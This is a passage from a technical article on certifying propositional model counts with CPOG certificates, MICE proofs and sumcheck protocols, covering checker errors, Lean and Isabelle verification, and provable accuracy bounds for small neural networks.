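2. **The formula implies the circuit.** Suppose both clauses are true but b = 0. Then x3 = 0 and a = 0. Since x3 = 0, the clauses force x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, which makes a equal to 1, a contradiction.
3. **The circuit implies the formula.** Suppose b = 1 but the first clause is false, so that x1 = x3 = 0. Since x1 = 0, a must be 0, and then b must be 0 too, a contradiction. The argument for the second clause is the same.

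Each argument starts from the negation of the claim it proves and derives forced values until they contradict one another. The certificate lists the clauses to use and their order, so the checker doesn't have to search for them.

The third part is easy to produce, because it takes only one pass through the circuit for each clause of the formula. The second part is much harder in general, and producing it may require many calls to a satisfiability solver.

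### Counting by claims

An ordinary proof of unsatisfiability can certify a count only indirectly. The solver can list every solution, forbid each one with a new clause, and prove that no others remain. *Proofs for Propositional Model Counting* (Fichte, Hecher and Roland, 2022) gives the example (a OR b) AND (c OR d). Each clause has three solutions and the clauses share no variables, so the formula has 3 · 3 = 9 solutions, but a proof of unsatisfiability cannot express this multiplication.

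In the proof system MICE, a proof consists of claims about how many solutions part of the formula has under certain assumptions. In the running example, one claim is that there are four solutions with x3 = 1, and another is that there is one with x3 = 0. These two cases don't overlap and cover every possibility, so one rule adds their counts to give a total of five. Other rules multiply the counts of independent parts.

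While developing MICE, Fichte and colleagues found an error in sharpSAT, a counter that several others are based on. With preprocessing off, it reported four solutions for the formula "a AND b", which has one.

Before MICE, Capelli (2019), in *Knowledge compilation languages as proof systems*, introduced such a system based on annotated circuits and observed that most exact counters already produce such proofs implicitly.

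MICE cannot reuse the result for a repeated subproblem, which makes it slow on formulas with many shared subproblems. Bryant and colleagues compared MICE with CPOG on 90 formulas, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Both systems finished 75, and on these CPOG was typically 7.7 times as fast.

*Proof Complexity of Propositional Model Counting* (Beyersdorff, Hoffmann and Spachmann, 2023) proves that some formulas require exponentially long MICE proofs. *The Relative Strength of #SAT Proof Systems* (Beyersdorff, Fichte and colleagues, 2024) shows that a program can efficiently translate any MICE proof into a CPOG proof, and that some formulas with short CPOG proofs require exponentially long MICE proofs. Unless NP equals coNP, some formulas have no short CPOG proofs either.

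### Certificates of gigabytes and terabytes

Bryant and colleagues tested CPOG on 180 formulas from a 2022 model counting competition, the largest of which had 2.75 million clauses. The compiler D4 compiled 123 within 4,000 seconds each. The CPOG programs wrote and checked full proofs for 111 of those, with a limit of 10,000 seconds. This typically took 12.5 times as long as D4 took to compile the formula, and some proof files were larger than 150 GB.

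For seven more formulas, they could prove only that the circuit implies the formula. This half of the proof still makes the circuit's count a certified lower bound on the formula's count, because every solution of the circuit is also a solution of the formula.

Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, turn CPOG certificates into theorems in the proof checker Lean. They succeeded for 96 of the same 180 formulas, with certificates of up to 33.9 GB. They also certified counts of mathematical objects:

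| Objects | Count | Finding the count | Writing the certificate | Checking in Lean | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total dominating sets of a 10 × 10 torus grid | 1.68 × 10^28 | 3.3 s | 9 s | 15 s | 0.24 GB |
| Monotone Boolean functions of seven variables | 2.41 × 10^12 | 26 s | 117 s | 89 s | 1.7 GB |
| Latin squares of order 8 | 1.09 × 10^20 | 10 hours | 135 hours | 90 hours | 7,929 GB |

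A Latin square of order 8 is an 8 × 8 grid in which each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. Counting these squares was too large a problem for a single certificate, so Fichte and Szeider split it into 737 cases and proved in Lean that the cases add up to the total.

The size of the count has little effect on the certificate's length. The largest count in the table has the shortest certificate because its formula splits into two independent halves.

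### Short messages or no chance of error

Sumcheck can be compared directly with the certificate in the first row of the table. A total dominating set is a selection of cells in which every cell of the grid has a selected neighbour, and a torus grid is one whose opposite edges are joined. The formula has 100 variables, one for each cell, and 100 clauses, each containing the four neighbours of a cell. Every variable appears in four clauses, so it has degree 4 in the product of the clauses, and a sumcheck prover would send 500 field elements. At 16 bytes each, they would take up 8 kilobytes, about 1/30,000 of the size of the certificate. With a prime above 2^100, a false count would pass with probability below 1 in 3 × 10^27.

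An ordinary sumcheck prover would have to add up about 2^100 terms, while D4 found the count in 3.3 seconds and the certificate took another nine seconds. A prover like blic, which works with decision diagrams, could avoid most of this work if the diagrams stayed small.

For a small domain with little structure, however, sumcheck can give the smaller certificate. Suppose a network's failure circuit has 2^24 possible inputs and the compiler needs one node for every four of them, about the ratio in the decision diagrams for 16-pixel images. The graph would have about 4.2 million nodes and, at ten bytes per node, take up 42 MB, not counting the proof of equivalence. The GKR protocol needs about 156 KB for a circuit of a million gates on the same domain.

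| | Sumcheck | CPOG certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Length | n(d + 1) field elements | Grows with the compiled circuit and the proof, exponentially in the worst case |
| Checker's work | One pass through the circuit, plus the round checks | One pass through the certificate |
| Prover's work | About 2^n terms, unless it can use the circuit's structure | Depends on the structure of the formula |
| Chance of accepting a false count | At most nd/p | None, if the checker is correct |
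| Form | n rounds of messages | One file that anyone can check later |

Williams's Merlin-Arthur proofs combine features of both, since the prover writes them down once but each reader checks them with a random number.

CPOG certificates also reveal the whole function, so anyone who has the certificate for a network's failure circuit can find out which inputs fail. This helps when the network is public, but an owner who wants to keep the weights secret can't use the format.

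In principle, a prover could combine the two approaches by running the CPOG checker in a system such as Jolt, which proves that a program ran correctly, and sending only that proof. The reader would receive a short proof instead of gigabytes, but would have to accept a small chance of error and the system's cryptographic assumptions.

### Errors in checkers and protocols

A deterministic certificate is only as reliable as the program that checks it. Bryant and colleagues found a weakness in an earlier system, CD4, which checks new clauses with a rule from satisfiability solving. The rule guarantees that a satisfiable formula stays satisfiable, but it can remove some of the formula's solutions. For example, over three variables, x1 OR x3 has six solutions, and the rule permits adding the clause (x2 OR NOT x3), which leaves only four. Bryant and colleagues confirmed that CD4 could therefore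 accept an incorrect circuit from a faulty or malicious compiler.

An early version of their own format was also unsound. It allowed proofs to use clauses of the original formula when showing that an OR gate's inputs exclude each other, but the inputs have to exclude each other under every assignment, not only those that satisfy the formula. They discovered the problem while trying to verify the format in Lean.

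They then proved in Lean that their checker accepts only circuits equivalent to the formula and computes the count correctly. On all but the smallest problems, this verified checker typically took 3.5 times as long as their unverified one, written in C. Its users still have to trust Lean, including the compiler that turns the checker into machine code. They must also make sure that the checker has read the right formula, which they can do by having it print the formula back for comparison.

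Fichte and Szeider ran the unverified checker on 91 certificates, and it reported a wrong count for seven. In one case it gave 8,281,581,627,129,036,755 instead of 8,281,581,627,129,350,099. A mistake in simplifying fractions caused the errors, and changing one line corrected it. Fichte and Szeider also noticed that the verified checker relied on two unproved statements in a Lean library, and they supplied direct proofs that made those statements unnecessary.

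The checker's developers tested it on more than 12 million certificates for small formulas, most with deliberate errors. It accepted about 1.55 million, all of which had the correct count.

The Isabelle proof of sumcheck by Garvía Bosshard and colleagues covers the protocol but not a program that runs it. They first proved soundness and completeness from a short list of assumptions, such as the limit on the number of roots, and then showed that polynomials satisfy them. The first step can be reused for variants of sumcheck over other algebraic structures. They expected that Isabelle could generate a working program from their definitions with little extra effort, but left this for future work.

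A proof about a protocol may not cover the program that implements it. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues point to a published description of the Fiat-Shamir transformation that left some values out of the hash, which made several implementations vulnerable. A proof about interactive sumcheck would not have revealed this mistake.

*ArkLib*, a larger project from verified-zkEVM, is a Lean library for verifying succinct non-interactive arguments (SNARKs), which are short proofs that a computation was done correctly. It represents a protocol as a chain of reductions, each turning one claim into another, as a round of sumcheck does. General theorems show that a chain of secure reductions is itself secure. Lean's page about the project, also titled *ArkLib*, lists sumcheck among the parts already formalised. In a talk at Cambridge, Dao (2025) described the library as ongoing work and said that subtle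 bugs in the design and implementation of SNARKs were still common.

AI systems can now write much of such a formalisation. *VEIL*, by Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, presents a proof system for multilinear polynomials. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 wrote most of its Lean proofs under human supervision. Lean checks the proofs, but people must still check that the Lean statements match the paper and the software.

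The same applies to the question behind a count. Fichte and Szeider's theorem about Latin squares includes a proof that the formula's solutions correspond one-to-one with the squares. The definitions and proofs for Latin squares, including the split into cases, took 983 lines of Lean. For a neural network, someone would have to show that the failure circuit matches the network and its specification, whether they use a CPOG certificate or sumcheck to prove the count.

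### Bounds from understanding a network

Someone who only needs to know that a network is usually right can use a lower bound on its accuracy instead of an exact count. Gross and colleagues enumerated all the inputs of their small transformers mainly to have a baseline for proofs that require less computation. These proofs use an explanation of how a network works to establish such a bound.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general design, in which researchers turn their explanation of a network into a program that reads the weights and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. They prove that the bound always holds. The better the explanation fits the network, the less the program has to compute and the closer the bound can come to the true accuracy.

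For example, the four-bit network from earlier outputs 1 if 2x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 is at least 3, but it should do so only if at least three bits are 1. If x1 = 0, the two conditions are identical, so the network is right on at least 8 of its 16 inputs. If x1 = 1 and at least two of the other bits are 1, both conditions hold. This adds four more inputs and raises the lower bound on the network's accuracy from 50% to 75%. The exact accuracy is 13/16, or about 81%.

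Gross and colleagues used single-layer transformers that find the largest of four numbers below 64. A natural explanation is that these models give the largest number the most attention and then copy it to the output. A proof can therefore calculate the least attention the largest number can receive and the most the other numbers can disturb the output. If the worst case depends on only three numbers at a time, the proof must check 64^3 = 262,144 cases instead of 64^4, or about 16.8 million.

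Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding the mechanism better makes proofs shorter. They also used the tightness of the bounds to measure how well an explanation matched the network. But they could not substantially shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, and their networks lacked some standard components of larger transformers.

The main obstacle was that real weights never match an explanation exactly. The deviations have no pattern that a proof could use, so the bound must allow for all of them doing as much damage as possible at once. These allowances add up and weaken the bound. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates for typical cases, but these would not be guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* lists two further papers on the method, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

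A bound can be far from the exact value. On the domain of 16.8 million inputs, a proof of at least 95% accuracy would allow about 839,000 failures, whereas the transformers failed on about 13,000 inputs on average. Lower bounds also cannot rank two networks by accuracy, because the one with the weaker bound may be more accurate. With random sampling, if N inputs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N.

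A bound derived from a network's mechanism has no such uncertainty, and it may still be feasible to compute when the domain is too large for anyone to count the failures. But the reader needs the weights to run the program, unless the owner supplies a separate proof that it ran correctly on secret weights.
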